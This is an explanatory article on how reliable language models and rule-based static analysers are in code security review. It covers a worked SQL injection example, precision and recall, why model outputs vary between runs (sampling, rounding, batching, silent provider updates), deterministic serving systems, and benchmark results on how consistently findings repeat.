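# How reliable are language models in static analysis and security review? Varying outputs, long code and human guidance

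## What do language models do in static analysis, and what would make them reliable?

Static analysis checks a program's code for faults without running the program, whereas dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens. Security teams value static analysis because it can find weaknesses before the code ships. The conventional tools, called static application security testing (SAST) tools, apply rules that people wrote in advance. In the last few years, developers have also given parts of the work to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code that answer in text. These models can catch flaws that no rule describes, but their answers change from run to run, get worse on long or interdependent material, and often need checking by other tools or by people. How much these problems matter depends on the job.

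### A flaw in ten lines

The invented Python program below serves a web page that lists a customer's orders.

```python
 1  import sqlite3
 2  from flask import Flask, request
 3  app = Flask(__name__)
 4  @app.route("/orders")
 5  def orders():
 6      name = request.args.get("customer", "")
 7      query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
 8      db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
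 9      rows = db.execute(query).fetchall()
10      return {"orders": rows}
```

This code allows an attack called SQL injection. Line 6 reads a name from the visitor's request, which can contain any text. Line 7 pastes that text into a command in SQL, the language of databases, and line 9 runs the command. The name Smith works as the programmer intended, but if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the database receives the condition `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the page lists everyone's orders.

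Analysts call line 6 the *source*, where untrusted data enters. The call in line 9 is the *sink*, the dangerous operation that the data may reach, and the path from line 6 through line 7 to line 9 is the *taint flow*. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the SQL text has a question mark in place of the name. The program sends the name to the database separately, as data, so the database cannot run it as a command.

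A SAST tool finds the flaw in two steps. It first parses the code into a syntax tree, a graph of the order in which statements can run, and a graph of how values move between statements. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls these structures intermediate representations. The tool then searches them for a path from any function on its list of sources to any function on its list of sinks. *Static Code Analysis*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, counts the path as a vulnerability if no step in it cleans the data. The tool reports a *finding*, normally a type of flaw and a place in the code.

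The ten lines have another problem, which the parameterised query does not fix. They don't check who is making the request, so any visitor who types a customer's name can read that customer's orders. This is a serious flaw in a shop, but the same code would be fine in a public register of museum loans, and a reviewer can't tell from the code alone which of the two it is.

### What conventional tools do well and badly

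A rule-based analyser gives the same output whenever it applies the same rules to the same code, and its search covers every place that fits a rule. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on a benchmark of 108 flaws in 20 open-source web applications, each flaw backed by a working exploit. All of them work for Snyk, and they tested the company's own analyser, Snyk Code. It scanned the 20 applications in 8 minutes. Three scans, two of them a month after the first, gave byte-identical findings. It caught all 11 open redirects (links that forward a visitor to an address of the attacker's choosing) and all 16 path traversals (requests that reach files outside the permitted folder).

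That result is for one product, tested by its maker, and identical output depends on the version staying fixed and the analysis getting through the code. The analysis may not get through. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three widely used analysers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 cases of C and C++ code. With Semgrep, 79% of the cases had parser or timeout warnings, although every run reported success.

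False alarms are a common complaint about SAST tools, and projects such as *Memoir* (2026) exist only to weed them out. *Memoir* cites several studies in which false-positive rates on real projects frequently exceed 50%. Makers of these tools mostly prefer a needless warning to a missed flaw. In an example from *QASecClaw* (2026), a tool reports SQL injection because user input appears near a database query, even though the query is already parameterised. Tools also cannot trace data through closed-source components and external systems, so they cannot establish that the data is safe when it comes out. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, notes that sorting through the warnings can take more developer time than the defects are worth, and that fixed rules do not improve from the decisions people make while sorting.

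Missing rules cause the opposite error. If line 9 called a database library that nobody had listed as a sink, the tool would report nothing. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from the research literature. Together they cover 161 types of weakness, but most concentrate on a few well-known ones such as injection and memory errors. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that the standard CodeQL queries caught only a fifth of 130 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs).

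Language models may also help find flaws that depend on what the code is intended to do. The Snyk benchmark contains three authorisation flaws similar to the missing check in the order page. Snyk Code found none of them, while the configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, each found two or three. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* has long listed access control, authentication and the insecure use of cryptography among the problems that are hard to detect automatically.

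### Three jobs for a model

The most obvious way to use a language model is to give it code and ask it to find flaws. Claude Code has a built-in command for this, `/security-review`. Some systems divide the work between a model and a conventional analyser. In IRIS, one of the tools that Wang and colleagues survey, the model judges which functions are sources and sinks for a given weakness, and the analyser searches for paths between them. The model can therefore supply rules that the analyser lacks, while the analyser enumerates the paths, which it does well.

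Language models also sort the warnings that a SAST tool produces. The model gets one finding with the surrounding code and decides whether the flaw is real. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares agents built for this purpose and gives "alert fatigue" as the motive, meaning that developers who see too many false warnings stop trusting the tool. Dismissing a real flaw is a more serious mistake than keeping a false alarm, because the flaw may never come up again, while the false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

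Models also extract security requirements from specifications (protocol standards, design documents and product descriptions). Suppose the shop's specification includes the sentence "Customers may view only their own orders." Once that sentence is on a list of requirements, the missing check is a definite fault that a person or a program can look for. In HYPERION, also in the survey by Wang and colleagues, a model reads the promises made to users on a blockchain application's front end, and a separate analysis of the contract's compiled code shows whether they hold. If the model misses a requirement, the omission is hard to notice because nobody tests the code against it.

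### Tokens, windows, agents and harnesses

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units often a few characters long. Line 7 of the example is perhaps twenty tokens. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, most of which used models from 2023, had windows of 768 to 32,768 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, the largest window holds about 3,000 lines of code, while the biggest application in the Snyk benchmark has about 60,000. Newer models have much longer windows, but a large code base still exceeds them.

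Most current security products therefore run the model as an *agent*, which means it works in a loop. It requests a file, reads it, calls a search tool and picks the next file, repeating these steps before it writes up its findings. The software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, files and checks is called the *harness*.

The harness can affect which flaws a model reports. In the version of `/security-review` that Tal and colleagues ran, the built-in prompt instructed the model to leave out one class of flaw and to report two others, including open redirects, only at extremely high confidence. Twenty of the 108 flaws belonged to these classes, and Claude Code with the model Opus 5 matched 9 of them. When the researchers replaced the built-in prompt with a general audit prompt, the same model at the same effort setting matched 16, with hardly any change on other flaws. Each figure comes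 from a single run, and the runs were a month apart, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but all seven differences within these classes favored the general prompt. Quoting such a score for the model alone can mislead, because the score also depends on the harness and the date.

### Precision, recall and repeatability

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real flaws. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that appear among the findings. In the Snyk benchmark, Snyk Code reported 425 findings, of which 89 matched one of the 108 known flaws, giving a recall of 82% and a precision of 21%. Claude Code with Opus 5 reported 114 findings, of which 85 matched, giving a recall of 79% and a precision of 75%.

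Both measures depend on the *reference set*, the list of flaws against which evaluators score the findings. Of Snyk Code's 336 unmatched findings, 87% were in classes that the benchmark did not score, such as passwords left in the code, and many of these may be real flaws. Within the scored classes, its precision was 69%. The AI tools also reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that the people who compiled the reference set had missed. Tal and colleagues therefore treat measured precision as a lower bound.

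The results also depend on what counts as a match. Their rule requires a tool to identify the right class of flaw and, for most flaws that cross files, to locate both the source and the sink to within two lines. OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 34 flaws under that rule and 80 when finding the right file was enough. It had often pointed to the top of the function containing the dangerous call rather than to the call itself.

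*Repeatability* is how consistently identical runs return the same findings. Snyk Code was perfectly repeatable across three identical scans, and it missed the same 19 flaws each time. A flaw that a given setup misses in every run is a *systematic miss*. When a tool is perfectly repeatable, all its misses are systematic, so further scans would not find them.

A tool can flag vulnerable code without detecting the vulnerability. Tang and colleagues describe a vulnerability in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. CodeQL gave an overflow warning on one check in the vulnerable version. The developers fixed the vulnerability by rejecting an empty header field and left that check unchanged. CodeQL gave the same warning on the repaired code, seven lines further down. An evaluator who looked only at the vulnerable version would have counted the first warning as a detection.

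This case was typical. Tang and colleagues calculated the AUROC for every configuration, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable case draws more alerts than a randomly chosen repaired one, with ties counting half. The analysers scored between 0.495 and 0.526, where random guessing would score 0.5. The number of alerts in the changed files therefore gave almost no indication of whether the flaw was still there, even if a tool produced the same number on every run.

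A model's findings can also be correct but inconsistent. Because its output involves some random choice, a model might report the injection in line 9 in only six runs out of ten, so it is unsafe to rely on a single run. Tal and colleagues ran each AI configuration once per application, so the 85 matches for Claude Code don't show whether a second run would return the same 85. A reliable setup needs precision, recall and repeatability, and a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

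### Why rare flaws make precision hard

Because real flaws are rare, a tool can score well on tests and still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 20 of the 10,000 functions in a code base contain a flaw, a tool with a recall of 90% finds 18 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,980 sound functions. Only 18 of its roughly 218 findings are real, a precision of about 8%.

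In general, if $p$ is the share of functions with a flaw, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Raising recall to 100% would increase the precision in the example only to 9%. For half of its findings to be real, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.18%. The same tool can look excellent in a test because many test sets, including the one by Tang and colleagues, contain as many flawed cases as sound ones. With $p$ at one half, the formula gives a precision of 98%.

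Sorting the findings afterwards is attractive for this reason. Suppose a model reviews the 218 findings, keeps 90% of the real ones and discards 90% of the false ones. About 16 real and 20 false findings remain, so precision rises from 8% to 45%. However, two more real flaws are lost, which lowers recall to 81%. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the code that misled the tool does not mislead the model too.

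Models clearly find real flaws in widely used software, which is impressive given this arithmetic. In October 2026, officials from the United States to Japan urged companies to patch two critical flaws that had been in PHP, a language used on nearly 70% of websites, for decades, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. The security company Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and another company, Wiz, had independently found both. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and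 confirmed 94.2% as real, including duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. One published entry is a critical SQL injection in the publishing platform Ghost that anyone could exploit without logging in. The dashboard cannot show how many flaws the models missed or how many of the 31,590 candidates without outside review are real, so a team with a new list of findings still has to work out how far it can rely on that list.

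## Why does a model give different answers to the same input?

A team that gives the same code to the same model twice may get two different lists of findings. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model picks each token partly at random. Some comes from rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. Both kinds of variation grow when the model works as an agent, because an early difference changes which files it reads. The company that hosts the model may also change it between two runs without announcing it.

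### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token $i$ as

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

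where $z_i$ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the harness chooses.

Suppose a model has read the order page with the SQL injection and is about to write its verdict, which can be either "vulnerable", with a score of 2.4, or "safe", with a score of 2.0. At temperature 1, the probability of "vulnerable" is $e^{2.4}/(e^{2.4}+e^{2.0})$, or about 60%, so the model reports the flaw in roughly six runs out of ten. Temperature doesn't change the scores, but lowering it makes the higher-scoring token more likely. The probability of "vulnerable" rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.2 and 98% at 0.1, and falls to 55% at a temperature of 2.

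At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. This method, called *greedy decoding*, always gives "vulnerable" in the example. A user can also keep the temperature above zero and fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that the generator repeats the same draws. In theory, either setting makes the output repeat exactly.

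Setting the temperature to zero can make a model perform worse, though. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents that had to try to fix 500 reported problems in open-source projects. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. A stronger model, Devstral-2, solved about 64% both at zero and at its usual setting of 0.2. A team therefore has to test how temperature zero affects its own model before using it to reduce random variation.

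### Why the order of a sum matters

In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. The test produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

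Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the scores must have differed between runs. Computers store these scores as *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines' engineers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token.

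Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and the usual explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next is concurrency. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the cores finish.

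Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the computation that produces a model's next token normally contains no additions of that kind. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one. When programmers do split a sum among cores, they can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The test involved floating-point numbers and plenty of concurrency, so the two together are not enough to make results vary.

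### How other people's requests change the result

The number of requests that the server handles at once varies as requests arrive and finish. The server processes many users' requests together, in a *batch*, because a GPU is most efficient when it does a lot of work in parallel. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size.

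*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how other requests in a batch can change a result. In its example, a request requires adding four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, on a GPU with two processors. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep both processors busy. One computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the result is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If three more requests join the batch, each processor has whole sums to compute, and one processor adds the four numbers from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in the last digits.

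A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch, and most fast kernels don't have this property. The server is still deterministic in that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so to the user the other requests act like a random input.

Servers also cut long prompts into chunks and reuse stored intermediate results when two prompts begin with the same text. Either can change the order of the additions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts cut into chunks of different sizes. On vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the scores for the next token were identical in only 49 of 90 comparisons. This can affect security reviews because their prompts often contain long stretches of code.

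Different scores often lead to the same answer. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answer changes, using GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B greedily on SGLang, another serving program, at three levels of load, changing only the load between runs. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would hardly have noticed the changes.

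The number format a model runs in can also change its answers. Two common formats, BF16 and FP16, both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision, so its rounding error is about one eighth as large. A provider may run the same model in BF16 on one machine and FP16 on another. Du, Khan and colleagues' *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the two formats on identical hardware, using small models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. The two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

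These differences matter more for some models than for others. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved about two thirds of the problems, switched between right and wrong on 2%. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs, only 26% were identical across the formats, but the two versions got the same test result, pass or fail, on 98% of the tasks. Comparing the text of outputs therefore greatly overstates how often their substance changes.

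### How a rounding error changes a word

The errors are tiny, and usually the leading token is far enough ahead that they make no difference. Let $z_1$ be the highest score, $z_2$ the second highest, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the amounts by which rounding shifts them. The second token overtakes the first when

$$\delta_2-\delta_1 > z_1-z_2.$$

The right-hand side is the *margin* between the two tokens. Du and colleagues prove a general version of this condition that covers every token in the vocabulary. In one of their models, changing the format shifted a score by about 0.026 on average. A shift of that size would not change the verdict on the order page, where the margin is 0.4. But if "safe" scored 2.00 and the other token 2.01, an error that raised "safe" by 0.02 would reverse the verdict.

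Measurements confirm that the leading token changes mainly where the margin is small. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small Qwen2.5-0.5B model on a set of texts, once with each text alone and once in a batch of 32, and recorded the leading token at 32,640 points. It changed at 62 points, all with margins below 0.05, though only 4.3% of all points had margins that small. Nothing changed when they ran each text alone a second time, so the batch must have caused the changes.

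Coarser formats produce more flips. In BF16, the scores in that model lay on a grid with steps of 0.0625, so two tokens with close scores can easily round to the same value. In a further comparison, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation. Du and colleagues also found that exact ties were common. Their smallest model diverged on 59 prompts, and 30 of these had an exact tie in BF16 at the point where the texts separated.

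A team that checks repeatability with one file and one level of traffic may wrongly conclude that its setup is deterministic, because the effect of batching depends on the length of the text and the size of the batch. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at more than half of the points, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. Batching has no effect for some shapes because their kernels happen to add numbers in the same order.

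Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero, because it shifts the probabilities the software uses to pick each token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the shifts were considerable for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This suggests that a model will usually repeat a verdict whose probability is near 1, but may not when the possible verdicts are about equally likely.

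The flip can also happen before the verdict. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a change in an unimportant word can alter the reasoning that follows. For example, one review of the order page might begin with "The name comes from the visitor's request", follow the name to the database call and report the injection. Another might begin with "The function returns a customer's orders", examine who is allowed to see them and report the missing check. Both openings are true, and a model could give them almost equal probability.

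In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again under ordinary traffic. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. The measure counts only exact matches, so it doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a new line of argument.

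### Why agents diverge further

The text an agent generates determines its actions, and the results of those actions become part of its input. If two runs open different files, they continue with different evidence. Tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Each configuration attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. Runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero only delayed the median point of divergence from the 5th token to the 56th.

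In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero tried to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

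Agents also differ in how early their repeated runs diverge. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required searching for documents and combining facts from them, running each question ten times per model at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

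*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that runs drift gradually off the expected path, which is evidence against the idea that the first wrong turn decides the outcome. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, a call off the expected path made the next one about 23 percentage points more likely to be off it too. If a single early mistake were decisive, successful and failed runs should differ clearly from the first tool calls onward, and runs that left the path earlier should fail more often. The study could not cleanly test the second prediction, because the runs that left early had already been following the path less closely before their first clear departure.

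The two accounts are compatible, since runs can diverge in the first few words while success or failure develops over many steps. The Django example fits this reading, because the failed run found the right file despite its narrower search and went wrong only when it inserted the method. The narrower search may have contributed, but one pair of runs cannot prove that it did. In a security review, then, a run can still succeed after an unlucky first search, but an agent that has begun to drift needs something to correct it. Security findings also vary from run to run.

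### Changes by the provider

The model behind a name can also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many ways a provider can alter a service without announcing a new version. The provider can retrain the model, store its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), edit the standing instructions that precede the user's text, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a different model. A fixed seed or a temperature of zero reduces variation within one version, but neither prevents these changes.

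Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine providers disclose about their models. All nine offer model names that include a date or version number, and five document how to stay on one fixed version. Only two publish which version each general name currently refers to. A general name can refer to different versions over time, as `deepseek-chat` has since May 2024. None of the nine providers gives outsiders enough information to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety reports. The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often providers change models in secret.

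Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes from outside. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate, so they compared averages over 24 requests before and after each point in time. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or just under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

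No provider confirmed these changes, so they remain suspected. Two providers declined to give details, though one said that it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where a provider reveals token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that does not need those probabilities. It searches for prompts on which the top two tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model visibly alters the output for those prompts.

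A security team can partly protect itself from model changes by requesting a fixed version of the model and recording the version name and date with every finding. Without that record, the team may not know whether a finding disappeared after a month because the code changed, the model changed or the output varied by chance.

### What deterministic serving costs

Whoever runs the server can remove the effect of traffic. Thinking Machines did so with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. These kernels were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs, or 42 seconds after some optimization, compared with 26 seconds for the normal kernels.

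vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. Xin and colleagues measured their latency, the waiting time per output token, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal value. One demanding user can slow down everybody else. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven requests. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

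Newer systems are designed to keep the fast kernels. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, first generates tokens normally, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the order of addition stays the same. If a token differs, the system discards it and all later tokens, then continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests never need this correction, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check.

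Most fast kernels already give a request the same result in any position within a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, relies on this property. It processes each prompt alone and, while the model is generating output, adds dummy entries to keep the batch size constant. In their tests, it produced 15% to 324% more output in the same time than batch-invariant serving did.

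Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, reduced latency to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. They observed that many fast kernels are themselves batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only because the server uses it to choose kernels and their settings. Detent analyses the program that makes this choice and finds the few values through which the batch can influence it. It fixes these values in advance, searching for the fastest ones for each kind of traffic. In the GSM8K test, Detent gave identical texts at the two higher loads and was about as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode.

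Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42. On conversations, LLM-42 had 15% to 20% higher latency than Detent, even when only 2% of requests needed determinism. On long documents, LLM-42 processed slightly more text per second than Detent as long as no more than a fifth of requests needed determinism. Detent took up to 4.17 times as long when its values had been tuned for a different kind of traffic.

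A mode labelled "deterministic" does not always give identical results. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under different batches, chunk sizes and uses of stored results. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores throughout. With Gemma3-4B, every configuration of both programs had mismatches in every category, and vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons between chunk sizes. A mismatch in the last bits need not change a token, but these results show that a mode can be deterministic for one model and not for another. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, though it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

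Another approach is to train the model so that fewer tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised small margins during training and reduced flips by 35%. The share of texts that depended on the batch fell from 54% to 38%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This method does not guarantee that flips won't occur.

Teams that run an open-weight model on their own hardware can use these methods now. With a slowdown as small as Detent's, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid them. Customers of a hosted model can use them only if the provider offers them. All these systems guarantee identical output only while the model, hardware and software stay the same.

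### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same input every time, but that answer may be wrong. Suppose the two scores for the order page were reversed, with "safe" at 2.4 and "vulnerable" at 2.0. At temperature 1, the model would still report the injection in about four runs out of ten, so a second or third run might catch it. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, it would never report it. Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude correctness from their formal definition of determinism.

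Models can repeat their mistakes even when sampling is on. In Mehta's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent and most accurate of the four models. Yet 61% of its errors were on questions where it took at most two different paths in ten runs and usually reached the same wrong answer. A few of these may be scoring mistakes. Mehta judged that about 30% of the consistent "errors" on the hardest questions, across all models, were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

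The guarantee also covers only identical input. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which models' performance shifted substantially after changes that didn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as different spacing, punctuation or order of examples. Programmers constantly change code in ways unrelated to security. Suppose a programmer renames the variable in line 6 of the order page, and the SQL injection disappears from the next report even though the flaw is still there. If the server is deterministic, traffic can't be the reason, but the new name alone may have made the model miss the flaw.

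## How much do security findings change from one run to the next?

In tests published in 2026, the flaws a model reported varied considerably between scans of the same code. Some findings came back every time, and others appeared only once. The number of findings often stayed about the same, so a team that tracks only the total could easily miss the change.

### Ten small applications, scanned five times

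Snyk, which sells the analyser Snyk Code, tested repeatability on ten small JavaScript web applications. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code in five configurations, which combined three Claude models with different effort settings. They ran each configuration five times on each application with the same prompt, for a total of 250 runs. The reference set is the 44 findings that Snyk Code reports, which were the same in all five of its scans. This benchmark is separate from Snyk's collection of 108 exploitable flaws.

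With each configuration counted separately, 158 of the models' findings matched the reference set, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings outside the reference set, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

| Configuration | Reference findings matched (of 44) | Matched in all five runs | Other findings | In one run only | In all five runs |
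|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

The most repeatable configurations also reported the fewest findings. Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of the 44 reference findings in every run and never matched the other 19. Sonnet 4.6 matched 36, but it also reported ten times as many findings outside the reference set as Opus did, and most of those appeared in only some runs.

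The scoring may explain part of the gap between 85% and 14%. A finding matched the reference set if its flaw type was correct, regardless of location. For the other findings, two reports counted as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed. If a model reported the same doubtful flaw on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, those reports would count as two findings that each appeared once.

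One-off findings also make up a larger share of the combined list than of any single report. Besides the 80 findings that appeared once and the 22 that always appeared, 24 appeared in two runs, 23 in three and 12 in four. Counting each finding once for every run it appeared in gives a total of 355, and the 80 one-offs are 23% of that. So a developer reading the extra findings from one run could expect about a quarter of them to be missing from the other four runs. That is still a lot, but well below the 50% that Snyk emphasises.

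### A false alarm and a probable flaw, both in every run

One of the ten applications contains a function that looks like a database query but only writes the SQL command it receives to a log and returns an empty list. The code pastes a visitor's text into that command, just as line 7 of the order page does, but there is no database to attack. All 25 model runs on this application reported SQL injection, and Snyk Code correctly reported none.

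In another application, a function deletes a to-do item by adding its identifier to the end of the text `DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = `, and this time a real database runs the command. All 25 runs again reported SQL injection, while Snyk Code did not. Tal and colleagues think that the models are probably right and that their own product has a gap.

Both findings appeared in every run and count as unmatched, although one is false and the other is probably real. If every run placed them on the same lines, these two pieces of code account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that always came back. Repetition across runs is therefore poor evidence that a finding is correct.

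Misses can be just as stable. Opus 4.6 at high effort gave the same result in all five runs on the largest application, which has about 380 lines of code, and missed every path traversal in the reference set.

Snyk Code defines the reference set, so its score of 100% means only that it agrees with itself. Anyone can count how often a model repeats a finding without knowing whether the finding is right, but the division into matched and unmatched findings depends on Snyk Code. The results therefore support the conclusion that a model is likely to repeat a finding that Snyk Code also reports, perhaps because both tools recognise the same familiar patterns. They cannot show how accurate the models are or whether Snyk Code is better. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this, but in one place they call the matched findings "true positives", which their design cannot establish.

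### Steady totals, changing lists

A model's findings can vary even when it doesn't choose which code to read. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe a system from IBM Research that uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in a program, so the model only has to judge each one. They gave GPT-5 mini the same 8,115 places in Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the runs reported 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one.

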